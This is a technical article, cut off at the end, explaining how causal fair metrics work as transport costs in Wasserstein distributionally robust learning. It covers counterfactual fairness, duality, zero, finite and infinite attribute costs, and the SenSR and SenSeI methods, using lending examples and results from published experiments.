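# Causal fair metrics as transport costs in Wasserstein robust learning

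## Background: individual fairness, causal models and the Wasserstein adversary

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains predictive models to perform well on populations that differ somewhat from the training data. During training, an imaginary adversary alters the data to make the model's errors as large as possible, and the model learns to limit those errors. The adversary has a limited budget, and a transport cost determines how much of it is used to turn one data point into another. This cost is usually ordinary geometric distance, but some researchers in algorithmic fairness instead use a causal fair metric, which leaves out differences between two people caused by a protected attribute, such as sex or race. The adversary can then replace people with counterparts of another sex or race using little of its budget, so a model that treats the counterparts differently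 performs poorly in training.

A lending case shows why causes matter to fairness. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the "cohort default rate", the average rate of loan default associated with a particular college. This default rate contributed a subscore to each applicant's total, and a higher total brought a better interest rate. According to the Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that closed the case, the subscore was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to drop the variable.

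If a lender deleted race from every record, a college's default rate would still affect its decisions in the same way. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call ignoring protected attributes "fairness through blindness". They explain that it fails because of "redundant encoding", which means that other data reveal the deleted field. For example, removing the entries for sex and "interested in" from a man's Facebook profile would almost surely not hide his homosexuality, because his male friends' stated preferences help to predict it. Deleting every input that reveals a protected attribute would throw away useful information, since many of these inputs are also relevant to the decision (Earnest's staff had picked the model's variables as likely predictors of default). The method described here tries to use what an input reveals about the applicant while discounting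 the part that the protected attribute produced.

### Individual fairness and its metric

Dwork and colleagues' alternative to blindness is to state openly which people count as similar for a given task, and then to require similar treatment for them. Their classifier $M$ is randomized: it assigns each person $x$ a probability distribution $Mx$ over outcomes, for instance a 70% chance of approval. Given a distance $d$ between people and a distance $D$ between distributions, $M$ is individually fair if, for every pair of people $x$ and $y$,

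$$D(Mx, My) \le d(x, y).$$

This is a Lipschitz condition, which caps how fast the output can change as the input changes. For a yes-or-no loan decision, with total variation as $D$, the left side is the difference between the two applicants' approval probabilities. Applicants at distance 0.05 can then differ by at most five percentage points, and those at distance zero must have the same chance of approval. Later papers often write the condition for a model $h$ as $d_{\mathcal Y}(h(v),h(v')) \le L\,d_{\mathcal V}(v,v')$, where the constant $L$ sets how strict it is.

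The condition has no content until someone chooses the metric $d$. A subscore like Earnest's satisfies the condition if $d$ treats a gap in college default rates as a large difference between applicants, but violates it if $d$ ignores colleges. The formula doesn't determine which metric is right. It also doesn't guarantee a useful model, since a lender that gives everyone the same odds satisfies the condition under any metric. Dwork and colleagues therefore minimize a loss function subject to the condition.

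They acknowledged that the metric was among the hardest parts of their proposal. Ideally, it expresses the truth about who is similar for the task. Failing that, it is society's best approximation, open to public discussion, which a regulator might impose or a civil rights organization might propose. They thought machine learning could build much of the metric for pairs of people in the same group, but that pairs from different groups, the ones that matter for discrimination, might need human insight and domain knowledge. In a footnote, they require $d$ to be nonnegative, symmetric and zero from a person to themselves, but they also allow it to be zero between two different people. This allowance matters a good deal for what follows.

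### Structural causal models, interventions and twins

A causal model supplies a rule for comparing people across groups. A structural causal model (SCM) gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own:

$$V_i := f_i(V_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}, U_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(i)$ stands for the "parents", or direct causes, of variable $i$, and the noise $U_i$ for everything else that affects it. The causal arrows form no loops. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, also assume that the noise terms are independent of one another. This rules out hidden common causes, which is a strong assumption for social data.

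Consider an invented version of the lending case with two variables. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, coded 0 or 1, and let $X$ be the default rate of the applicant's college, in percent:

$$A := U_A, \qquad X := 6 + 4A + U_X.$$

Belonging to group 1 raises the default rate of the college a person attends by four percentage points. An intervention changes these equations. A hard intervention replaces an equation with a constant. For example, setting $X := 7$ puts everyone at a college with a 7% default rate and removes the link from $A$ to $X$. A shift intervention adds an amount to an equation and keeps the link, so adding 0.5 to the equation for $X$ raises everyone's college default rate by half a point and keeps the four-point gap between the groups.

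A shift in one variable also changes the variables downstream of it. Ehyaei and colleagues use a three-variable model in which education is gender plus noise, and income is gender plus twice education plus noise. Raising education by 0.05 also raises income by 0.10, so the feature differences sum to 0.15, three times the original change in the person's academic talent.

A counterfactual is what one particular person's features would have been under an intervention. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in computing it in three steps. As an example, we use an applicant in group 1 whose college has a default rate of 11%.

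1. Abduction infers the noise from the observed features: $U_X = 11 - 6 - 4 = 1$.
2. Action replaces the equation for the protected attribute with $A := 0$.
3. Prediction runs the remaining equations forward with the old noise: $X = 6 + 0 + 1 = 7$.

Under the model, this applicant would have attended a college with a 7% default rate if he or she had belonged to group 0. The point $(0, 7)$ is the applicant's twin, obtained by changing the protected attribute, keeping the noise terms fixed and recomputing all downstream features. Changing only the attribute in the record gives $(0, 11)$, which represents a different person, with a noise term of 5, who attended a college with a far higher default rate than is usual for group 0.

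Abduction produced a single number because the noise in this example is additive. SCMs of this form, $V_i := f_i(V_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}) + U_i$, are called additive noise models, and if the functions are known, the noise can be recovered by subtraction. In other models, abduction may yield only a probability distribution over the noise. Kusner and colleagues describe one in which a person gets a job if qualified, unless the employer is prejudiced against the person's group. An unemployed member of that group may have been unqualified or may have faced a prejudiced employer, so it is uncertain whether the same person would have had a job in another group.

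Twins can have very different features. In the model with gender, education and income, a man with education 1 and income 1 (in standardized units) has noise terms 0 and −2. His twin is a woman with education 0 and income −2. Their differences in education and income add up to 4, while Ehyaei and colleagues, in their example, regard people as similar if they are within 0.1 of each other. An ordinary distance would therefore treat the twins as dissimilar.

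Which applicants count as twins depends on the structural equations. If group membership raised the default rate by two points instead of four, the twin of $(1, 11)$ would attend a college with a 9% default rate, and a model that treated $(1, 11)$ and $(0, 7)$ alike would be treating the wrong pair of applicants as equivalent.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues turn the comparison with twins into a definition. Write $\hat Y_{a'}$ for the prediction a person would receive if an intervention set the protected attribute to $a'$. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with observed features $x$ and attribute $a$, every outcome $y$ and every other possible value $a'$,

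$$\Pr(\hat Y_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat Y_{a} = y \mid x, a).$$

Both sides condition on the same observed person and differ only in the intervention. When the noise is recoverable and the classifier $h$ is deterministic, the definition reduces to the form in *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2024), which requires $h$ to return the same decision for all of a person's twins.

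This can require a model to use the protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices on color alone follows the rule of blindness but overcharges that race. If the relations are linear, a regression on color and race is equivalent to a regression on aggressiveness itself, and is counterfactually fair. In the college example, a score based on $X$ alone gives the twins 11 and 7, while the score $X - 4A$, which requires knowing $A$, gives both of them 7.

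Counterfactual fairness only constrains how a model treats twins. A lender could approve all applicants with a noise term below 1, reject all those at 1 or above, and still satisfy the definition, though two applicants on either side of the line might be practically identical. Individual fairness covers near neighbors but does not specify the metric, which Kusner and colleagues count as both a strength and a weakness. The two ideas can be combined by using a metric that is zero between twins and small between people whose noise terms differ slightly. An individually fair model under such a metric is counterfactually fair, and its decisions change only gradually as a person's own circumstances change.

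### The Wasserstein adversary

Checking the Lipschitz condition for every conceivable pair of people is infeasible, so Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, use an adversary. They start from the correspondence study, in which an investigator replaces names common among White applicants with names more common among Black applicants on résumés and looks for a change in the response. Their adversary is an optimization procedure that searches for the edits that most degrade the model's performance. A "moving budget" limits these edits so that the edited résumés stay comparable to the originals.

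Optimal transport makes the budget precise. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, ask the reader to picture two probability distributions as two piles of sand. A transport plan is an instruction for reshaping one pile into the other, stating how much sand goes from each origin to each destination, and the transport cost $c(z, z')$ is the price of moving one unit from $z$ to $z'$. The optimal transport cost between distributions $\mathbb P$ and $\mathbb Q$ is the price of the cheapest plan:

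$$W_{c,p}(\mathbb P, \mathbb Q) = \min_{\pi} \left( \mathbb E_{(z,z') \sim \pi}\left[c(z,z')^p\right] \right)^{1/p},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all joint distributions whose two marginals are $\mathbb P$ and $\mathbb Q$, and a larger exponent $p$ makes long moves disproportionately expensive. When $c$ is a true metric, this quantity is the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein ball $\mathbb B_\delta(\mathbb P)$ contains every distribution within radius $\delta$ of $\mathbb P$. (Researchers commonly keep the name when $c$ is not a true metric.)

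DRO then looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the smallest worst-case expected loss around the training data $\mathbb P_N$:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{\mathbb Q \in \mathbb B_\delta(\mathbb P_N)} \mathbb E_{\mathbb Q}[\ell(Z, \theta)].$$

With $\delta = 0$ this is ordinary training. With a positive radius the adversary may create people who appear nowhere in the data, which matters for fairness because a person's twin is usually not in the data either. Relative entropy, another popular way to bound the adversary, would not allow this. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) points out that relative entropy is infinite whenever a distribution puts weight where the original had none, so around a finite dataset the adversary could only reweight existing records.

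Yurochkin and colleagues describe two differences between the min-max problem and individual fairness. First, the min-max problem compares the model's output on an altered person with the original person's label, so it rewards accuracy as well as consistency, and the lender that gives everyone the same odds no longer passes automatically. Second, it averages over the dataset. One mistreated applicant among 10,000 can raise the average error rate by at most 0.0001, so the procedure detects only violations whose combined effect on the average is noticeable.

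### Duality and the price of movement

The supremum runs over an infinite-dimensional set of distributions, which looks intractable. A strong duality theorem turns it into a search over one number. For a loss $\psi$, under mild conditions,

$$\sup_{\mathbb Q \in \mathbb B_\delta(\mathbb P)} \mathbb E_{\mathbb Q}[\psi(v)] = \inf_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda \delta^p + \mathbb E_{v \sim \mathbb P}\left[ \sup_{v'} \left\{ \psi(v') - \lambda\, c(v, v')^p \right\} \right] \right\}.$$

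It takes only a few lines to prove that the theorem's right-hand side is an upper bound for every $\lambda \ge 0$. For any plan that respects the adversary's budget, the unused budget is nonnegative, so adding $\lambda$ times the unused budget to the expected loss cannot lower it. The sum equals $\lambda\delta^p$ plus the average of $\psi(v') - \lambda\, c(v,v')^p$, and that average is at most its value when the adversary chooses the best destination for each person separately. It is harder to prove that the lowest of these bounds is exact.

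The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of transport cost. Suppose a model classifies four applicants correctly, each making up a quarter of the data, and the transport costs to the nearest points where it would make an error are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Each error counts as a loss of 1, $p$ is 1, and the budget is 0.125. The adversary makes the lowest-cost moves first. Shifting the first two applicants uses $0.025 + 0.05 = 0.075$ of the budget. The remaining 0.05 is enough to shift half of the third applicant's probability, since a plan may split a data point. The worst-case error rate is therefore $0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.625$.

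The dual formula also gives 0.625 at $\lambda = 2.5$. The budget term is $2.5 \times 0.125 = 0.3125$, and the four applicants' net gains of 0.75, 0.5, 0 and 0 average another 0.3125. At this $\lambda$, moving an applicant is worthwhile only if the transport cost is at most $1/\lambda = 0.4$, the cutoff that Blanchet and Murthy derive for worst-case probabilities in general. The third applicant's cost equals the cutoff, and the fourth's exceeds it.

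The optimal multiplier, here 2.5, also shows how much the adversary would gain from a slightly larger budget. An extra 0.01 would move another $2.5 \times 0.01 = 0.025$ of the probability into error. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) states the general fact that the optimal multiplier is a supergradient of the worst-case loss as a function of the radius (the budget), so it bounds how fast that loss can grow. At the optimum, the multiplier times the unused budget is zero, a condition that also appears in *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations* (2026). Either the adversary uses the whole budget, or the budget is already so large that increasing it would not raise the loss and the multiplier is zero.

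Blanchet and Murthy prove the duality theorem for costs that are zero only between identical points, so their result excludes metrics that put twins at distance zero. *A Short and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) assumes only that the cost is measurable, takes values from zero to infinity and is zero from each point to itself. The proof also needs a technical condition that allows expectation and optimization to be interchanged. Duality can therefore hold even when the cost of moving between two different people is zero.

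### One shared budget or a ball around each person

Ordinary adversarial training, which hardens models against small malicious changes to their inputs, uses a different adversary. It gives every data point its own fixed ball and takes the worst point in each:

$$\mathbb E_{v \sim \mathbb P}\left[ \sup_{c(v, v')^p \le \delta} \ell(v', y, \theta) \right].$$

This adversary is pointwise, so moving one person less does not let it move another further. In the example with four applicants, a radius of 0.125 lets it reach only the first, for a worst-case error rate of 0.25. The distributional adversary achieved 0.625 with the same radius because it left the fourth applicant in place and used that applicant's share of the movement on the second and third. With $p = 1$ and equal $\delta$, the distributional adversary is always at least as strong, since moving every point by at most $\delta$ keeps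 the average movement within $\delta$. A radius taken from the adversarial-training literature therefore imposes a stricter robustness requirement in DRO.

The pointwise adversary is closely related to the limit of the Wasserstein ball as $p$ goes to infinity. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann explain that the longest moves dominate the total as $p$ grows, until in the limit only the longest move matters, regardless of how much probability is moved. Bounding the longest move therefore bounds every person's move. Both adversaries allow unlimited moves of zero distance, so if twins are at distance zero, either adversary can replace every person in the data with a twin, even at radius zero.

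## Choosing what the adversary may change: zero, finite or infinite cost

Every transport cost puts a price on changing a person's protected attribute, even if nobody chose that price on purpose. Let a record be $(x, a, y)$, where $x$ holds the features, $a$ is a protected attribute coded 0 or 1, and $y$ is the label, the outcome that the model should predict. Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification*, use a cost with a separate price for each part:

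$$c = \|x-x'\| + \kappa_A\,|a-a'| + \kappa_Y\,|y-y'|.$$

When $\kappa_A = 0$, the distance does not depend on the attribute, so the adversary can change it at no cost. A single change would exceed any finite budget with $\kappa_A = \infty$, so everyone keeps the attribute they have in the data. Ordinary Euclidean distance treats the attribute as one more coordinate and so assigns a finite cost to changing it. Changing the label also needs a cost, usually infinite, so that the adversary cannot create errors just by relabeling people.

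An extreme case shows how much depends on $\kappa_A$. Suppose that the label always equals the attribute, $Y = A$, and that the model simply predicts $A$. It makes no errors on the training data and uses nothing except the protected attribute. Freeze the label, set $p = 1$ and take a radius $\delta$ below 1. Every switch of the attribute turns a correct prediction into an error, and the budget pays for switching a share $\delta/\kappa_A$ of the population, so the worst-case error is

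$$\min(1,\ \delta/\kappa_A).$$

At a cost of 1, the error is $\delta$. At an infinite cost, it is 0 because the adversary can't change the only feature that matters. At zero cost, the adversary switches that feature for everyone, so the error is 1 whatever the radius.

These numbers determine which model DRO selects. If there are no other features, the alternative to predicting $A$ is to give everyone the larger group's label. This constant model errs on the smaller group, a share $q$ of the population, and the adversary can't increase its error. When the cost is zero, DRO selects the constant model, because its error is at most 0.5 while predicting $A$ has an error of 1. When the cost is infinite, predicting $A$ has an error of 0, so DRO selects it. When the cost is finite, DRO selects predicting $A$ as long as $\delta/\kappa_A < q$. With two equal groups and a cost of 1, the radius would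 have to exceed 0.5 before robust training stopped relying on the protected attribute, and at that radius the adversary could switch half the population.

Euclidean cost has two further problems as a fairness tool. First, it depends on how the data are coded. Analysts often divide each feature by its standard deviation, after which switching a 0/1 attribute has cost 2 if the groups are equal in size, but about 4.6 if one group makes up 5% of the data. Fairness gives no reason for a change of race to have a higher cost when the race is rare. Second, Euclidean cost assigns the lower cost to the wrong change. Take the loan applicant from the Background, who belongs to group 1 and attended a college with an 11% default rate. Switching only the attribute in the record, from $(1, 11)$ to $(0, 11)$, has cost 1. Moving to the applicant's twin, $(0, 7)$, has cost $\sqrt{17}$, or about 4.1. A Euclidean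 adversary therefore mostly tests whether the model uses the attribute field, and seldom reaches the twin.

### Zero: the adversary switches the attribute freely

Causal fair metrics take the zero price. In their work on causally fair DRO, Ehyaei and colleagues use the cost

$$c((v,y),(v',y')) = d(v,v') + \infty\cdot|y-y'|,$$

where $v$ holds the protected attribute and the features together, and $d$ is zero between twins. The label is frozen and the attribute is free. It would be natural to describe such a metric as excluding the protected attribute from the perturbations. That is true of the distance, which takes no account of the attribute. It is false of the adversary's moves, because the adversary can change the attribute of every person in the data without using any budget.

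If $d$ is the difference in noise terms, moving the loan applicant to the twin at $(0, 7)$ costs nothing, while moving them to $(0, 11)$ costs 4 because it raises the noise term from 1 to 5. Euclidean distance ranks these two moves in the opposite order.

For yes-or-no decisions with zero cost, the share of people whom the model treats differently from a twin is at most the worst-case error rate, even at radius zero. This is because a person and the twin share a label, so a model that decides differently about them must be wrong about one of them. If the worst-case error rate is 12%, at most 12% of people would get a different decision in another group. The bound works in one direction only, because someone the model already misclassifies counts once in the worst-case error, whether or not the model also gets the twin wrong. In that case, training does not push the two decisions to agree.

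Zero cost pushes a model to ignore the attribute but doesn't always force it to, as Ehyaei and colleagues work out for linear models. In the college example, a score $\theta_A A + \theta_X X$ differs between twins by $\theta_A + 4\theta_X$. If $A$ could be any real number, the adversary could change it without limit, and the loss would be unbounded unless $\theta_A + 4\theta_X = 0$. Training would then have to satisfy this equation exactly, as the score $X - 4A$ does. If $A$ has a bounded range, as Ehyaei and colleagues note it always does in real data, changing it at zero cost adds only a limited amount to the loss. A model may then keep some dependence on the attribute if the gain in accuracy outweighs the added loss.

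The cost can also be zero for some changes to the attribute and positive for others. Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, give the attribute a pseudometric, a distance that may be zero between different values. They call an attribute protected if all its values are at distance zero from one another, and "partially protected" if at least two of them are. An insurer might want this for age, with zero cost for moving among bands over 30 and a positive cost for moving between those bands and the teenagers.

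A zero cost for changing group membership suits someone who wants to know whether the same person would have fared differently in another group. It requires specifying what that person would be like in the other group, and keeping the label fixed assumes that they would deserve the same outcome there.

### Infinite: everyone stays in their group

Work on group fairness, which compares rates between groups instead of comparing individuals, often assigns infinite cost to changing a sensitive attribute. For example, equal opportunity requires that people who deserve the positive outcome receive it equally often in every group. Measures like this need stable group membership, because almost any lender would fail them if an adversary could switch attributes at zero cost. If a lender approves 25 of the 50 creditworthy applicants in each of two groups, the gap in approval rates is zero. The adversary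 could then exchange the 25 rejected members of group 1 with the 25 approved members of group 0, and the gap would become 100 percentage points, even though the lender's decisions don't depend on group membership.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, therefore set infinite prices on both the attribute and the label, which they describe as absolute trust in the recorded values. (These are the same three researchers who use the zero price in causally fair DRO.) They show what the Wasserstein ball then looks like. Each combination of attribute and label keeps its original share of the population, and the adversary can only reshape the features inside each combination. Writing $\mathbb P_{a,y}$ for the distribution of features among people with attribute $a$ and label $y$, a distribution $\mathbb Q$ with the same shares is in the ball if

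$$\sum_{a,y} \mathbb P(a,y)\; W_p(\mathbb Q_{a,y}, \mathbb P_{a,y})^p \le \delta^p.$$

The groups still share one budget, so the adversary can spend all of it on whichever group is easiest to exploit. Taskesen and colleagues had already found that, when both costs are infinite, computing the worst gap in equal opportunity is a knapsack problem. Each creditworthy person near the decision boundary has a weight equal to their distance from it and a value equal to the change in the gap if they cross it. The adversary moves people across the boundary, starting with those who have the highest value per unit of weight, until the budget runs out.

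A person in a small group has a high value, because changing one decision shifts a small group's rate more than a large group's. Ehyaei and colleagues show that when each person may move by at most $\delta$, the gap can grow by no more than the share of people within $\delta$ of the boundary, divided by the smaller comparison group's share of the data. If 1% of people are that close to the boundary and the smaller group is 5% of the data, the gap could grow by up to 20 percentage points. A model that looks fair to a minority in one dataset may therefore look unfair in another.

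Their experiments suggest this is a practical concern. They repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from eight standard datasets and found that group-fairness measures varied widely between samples, even when the model stayed the same. On HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit, they trained 10,000 support vector machines on samples of 1,000 and calculated the worst-case disparity within a radius of 0.01. This value is meant to be a safe upper estimate, and it usually exceeded the disparity in the full dataset.

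In this approach, fairness comes from the constraint or penalty on group rates, and the transport cost only makes that term robust. Without the term, an infinite cost gives no protection against discrimination by the model. If $Y = A$, a model that predicts $A$ has a worst-case error of 0, although it approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Taskesen and colleagues and *From Fragile to Certified* also keep the attribute out of the model's inputs, which rules out this model but still allows proxies such as a college's default rate. An infinite cost suits an auditor who trusts the group records and wants to know whether a measured gap would hold up in a slightly different population. It can't show what would have happened to an applicant had they been in the other group.

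### Finite: the price as trust in the record

Taskesen and colleagues interpret $\kappa_A$ as a measure of trust in the recorded attribute. This gives a finite cost a clear purpose, unlike the accidental cost in a Euclidean distance. For example, a lender that guesses applicants' race from their names and addresses will get some wrong, and training with a finite cost accounts for such errors. If $\kappa_A$ is 0.5, a radius of 0.05 allows the adversary to alter the attribute in up to 10% of records. Taskesen and colleagues also fix the overall group sizes, so the adversary must balance every switch with an opposite one.

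They tested the idea with logistic regression, adding a penalty for unequal opportunity and setting both transport costs to 0.5. They trained each model on only 150 people. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending, the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.25 with ordinary logistic regression to 0.11. The fairness penalty without the adversary reduced it only to 0.24, so most of the improvement came from robustness. But accuracy fell from 65% to 58%, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the loss as marginal. On Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the penalty reduced the gap from 0.08 to 0.06, and adding the adversary didn't reduce it further. Accuracy fell by one point. The adversary in these tests could change features as well as attributes and labels, so we can't tell how much the cost of 0.5 on the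 attribute contributed.

*Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto, 2021) also uses a general transport cost to guard against errors in the label and the attribute. Its main model uses the limiting Wasserstein ball with $p = \infty$, which limits how far each individual point can move. If changing the attribute has a finite cost, the adversary can change everyone's attribute when that cost is at most the radius, and no one's otherwise. The worst-case error of the model that predicts $A$ therefore jumps from 0 to 1 when the radius reaches the cost, instead of rising gradually with the radius.

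### Sensitive Subspace Robustness

The zero price predates the causal metrics. Yurochkin and colleagues use it in their method, Sensitive Subspace Robustness (SenSR), but they define the free moves by geometry instead of a causal model. They choose a set of "sensitive directions" in feature space and leave any movement along them out of the distance:

$$d_x(x_1,x_2)^2 = (x_1-x_2)^\top (I-P)\,(x_1-x_2).$$

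The matrix $P$ projects onto the span of the sensitive directions, so $I - P$ removes the part of a difference that lies in that span. In two dimensions, if the sensitive direction is horizontal, the distance between two people is their vertical separation. Changing the label has infinite transport cost, so the adversary cannot change it.

Yurochkin and colleagues find the sensitive directions in one of two ways. If the protected attribute is known for at least some people, they fit a logistic regression (or its multi-class version) that predicts the attribute from the other features, and use its coefficient vectors as the sensitive directions. If the attribute is unknown, they start from groups of examples judged comparable, such as a list of first names. They subtract each group's average and look for the main directions in which its members still differ. These differences should be irrelevant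 to the task, since the members are supposed to be alike in every way that matters for it.

Given a metric, SenSR poses the auditor's problem, which is the worst-case half of DRO for a model that is already fixed. This problem generalizes the correspondence study. In a prominent study of this kind, described in *SenSeI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. They chose in advance to vary only the name, while SenSR's auditor searches over every change the budget allows.

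By duality, the search splits into a separate problem for each person. The solution is what Yurochkin and colleagues call the "unfair map":

$$T_\lambda(x_i) = \arg\max_x \left\{ \ell((x, y_i), h) - \lambda\, d_x(x, x_i)^2 \right\}.$$

The unfair map sends each person to the comparable point where the model $h$ does worst, after a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of squared distance. The map also shows where the unfairness lies. In one illustration, a minority group sits to one side of a majority group, and ordinary logistic regression produces a decision boundary tilted to fit the majority. The unfair map moves minority points almost horizontally toward the majority, and the loss rises sharply.

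Training alternates between the map and the model:

1. Draw a small batch of people from the data, with equal numbers from each class.
2. For each person, search for the point $x^*$ that maximizes the loss minus $\lambda$ times the squared fair distance.
3. Compare the average squared distance of these moves with the budget. If the moves went over budget, raise $\lambda$; if they stayed under it, lower $\lambda$, but never below zero.
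4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce its loss on the moved points, using the original labels.
5. Repeat until the model settles.

In practice, the program carries out step 2 by first searching inside the sensitive subspace, where movement has zero transport cost, and then taking small steps in all directions. Yurochkin and colleagues found that if the steps in the first search are too small, the method may fail to reduce unfairness. The same audit also works on a finished model. If the worst-case loss on the audit data is only slightly above the ordinary loss, their theory implies that the gap is also small in the population, given enough data.

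#### Sentiment of names

Yurochkin and colleagues' first experiment used a neural network that classified words as positive or negative. Each word was represented by a GloVe embedding, a list of 300 numbers that summarizes how people use the word in text. The ordinary network was 95% accurate, but it also gave sentiment scores to people's names, which ought to have none. Using 94 names typical of White or Black Americans and of men or women, they compared the network's average scores between the races and between the genders. They also compared its scores for two sentences, one proposing to go out for Italian food and the other for Mexican food.

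SenSR learned its sensitive directions from about 11,000 baby names registered in New York City, only 32 of which were among the 94 test names. It used no information about anyone's race or gender. A second version used the 94 test names as sensitive directions.

| Training method | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| DRO with Euclidean cost | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
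| Sensitive directions removed, then ordinary training | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

The second and fourth rows are close to a direct comparison of finite and zero cost. Both methods train against a Wasserstein adversary and reach the same accuracy, but the race gap is about thirteen times as large with Euclidean cost. In the last row, using the test names as directions nearly eliminated the gaps between names, but the cuisine gap was almost five times as large as in the baby-name version. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness overfitting.

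SenSR does better than deleting the sensitive directions from the data, probably because the estimated directions are never quite right. Deletion leaves a small part of the difference between two names, and a neural network can amplify it. SenSR's adversary can move freely along the estimated directions and also has a positive budget for other changes. Crossing the small remaining difference uses little of this budget, so the model learns not to depend on that difference either.

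#### Income prediction

The second experiment used about 45,000 people from the Adult data. Three vectors spanned the sensitive subspace: the gender field, the race field, and the coefficients of a logistic regression predicting gender from the other fields. To measure individual fairness, Yurochkin and colleagues made copies of each record that differed only in gender and race, or only in whether the person was listed as a husband or a wife, and counted how often the model gave all copies the same prediction. They also measured how much the model's accuracy on each income class differed between groups. Because only a quarter of the people earned over $50,000, they used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes.

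| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Same result for husband and wife | Same result across gender and race | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 0.179 | 0.089 |
| Sensitive directions removed | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 0.145 | 0.064 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 0.082 | 0.070 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 0.068 | 0.055 |

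Removing the directions gives a perfect score across gender and race because the model no longer uses those fields, but the words "husband" and "wife" still affect its output in 13% of cases. Adversarial debiasing, which trains the model so that a second network can't predict the protected attribute from its predictions, narrows the group gaps but is less consistent for individuals than ordinary training. SenSR does best on every fairness measure except the gender and race score, but it loses four points of balanced accuracy.

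These consistency tests change one field and keep the rest of the record fixed. In the lending example, they would compare $(1, 11)$ with $(0, 11)$, not with its twin at $(0, 7)$. A lender that penalized every applicant from a college with a high default rate would therefore get a perfect score. The results show that SenSR makes a model insensitive to such edits, which is a narrower result than treating twins alike.

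### SenSeI: comparing outputs instead of losses

Yurochkin and Sun kept SenSR's metric in their successor method, SenSeI (Sensitive Set Invariance), but changed what the adversary maximizes. It now looks for moves that change the model's output, regardless of whether the new output is correct. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus a multiple $\rho$ of

$$R(h) = \sup\ \mathbb E\left[d_{\mathcal Y}(h(X), h(X'))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb E\left[d_x(X, X')\right] \le \epsilon,$$

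where $X'$ is the moved version of $X$. This closes the loophole for people whom the model misclassifies anyway, since a different output for a comparable person now adds to the penalty even when the original prediction was wrong. It also lets the user trade accuracy against fairness by adjusting $\rho$.

Yurochkin and Sun tested it on a classifier for toxic online comments, replacing identity terms such as "gay" or "straight" with 50 alternatives. With ordinary training, the classifier made the same decision on all 50 versions for 62% of comments. SenSR raised this to 73% and SenSeI to 77%, while balanced accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.4% with SenSR and 79.1% with SenSeI. Results varied by about four points between runs, so SenSeI's lead over SenSR is suggestive at best. A simpler method, which swaps identity terms at random and penalizes any change in output, reached 76%, so comparing outputs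 directly may matter more here than searching for the worst case.

In a task of predicting occupations from short biographies, swapping the pronouns left 94% of an ordinary model's predictions unchanged. Either SenSR or SenSeI raised this to about 98% without reducing accuracy. On Adult, SenSeI cut the gender gap further, to 0.043, and raised agreement between husband and wife to 94.5%. But its agreement across gender and race was 96.3%, lower than SenSR's, and balanced accuracy fell to 76.8%.

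### What a fixed linear subspace misses

SenSR's metric can match a causal one up to a constant factor. In the college example, where $X = 6 + 4A + U_X$, twins differ by 1 in $A$ and 4 in $X$. If $(1, 4)$ is the only sensitive direction, the projection distance between two people is $|\Delta X - 4\Delta A|/\sqrt{17}$, which is proportional to the absolute difference between their noise terms. Twins have the same noise term, so the distance between them is zero.

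SenSR would find this direction if it were given pairs of twins as comparable examples, because twins differ only along $(1, 4)$. It would miss it with the method used for Adult, which takes the attribute field as one direction and the regression that predicts the attribute as another. With $X$ as the only other feature, that regression can only point along $X$, so the two directions span the whole plane and every applicant is at distance zero from every other. The regression identifies what predicts the attribute, and the metric then ignores all variation along that direction, including variation that the attribute did not cause. With dozens of features, the error is smaller but of the same kind.

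Nonlinear effects cause trouble even with perfect knowledge of the twins. Consider an invented model in which education depends on the protected attribute, and income rises with the square of education:

$$E := A + U_E, \qquad I := E^2 + U_I.$$

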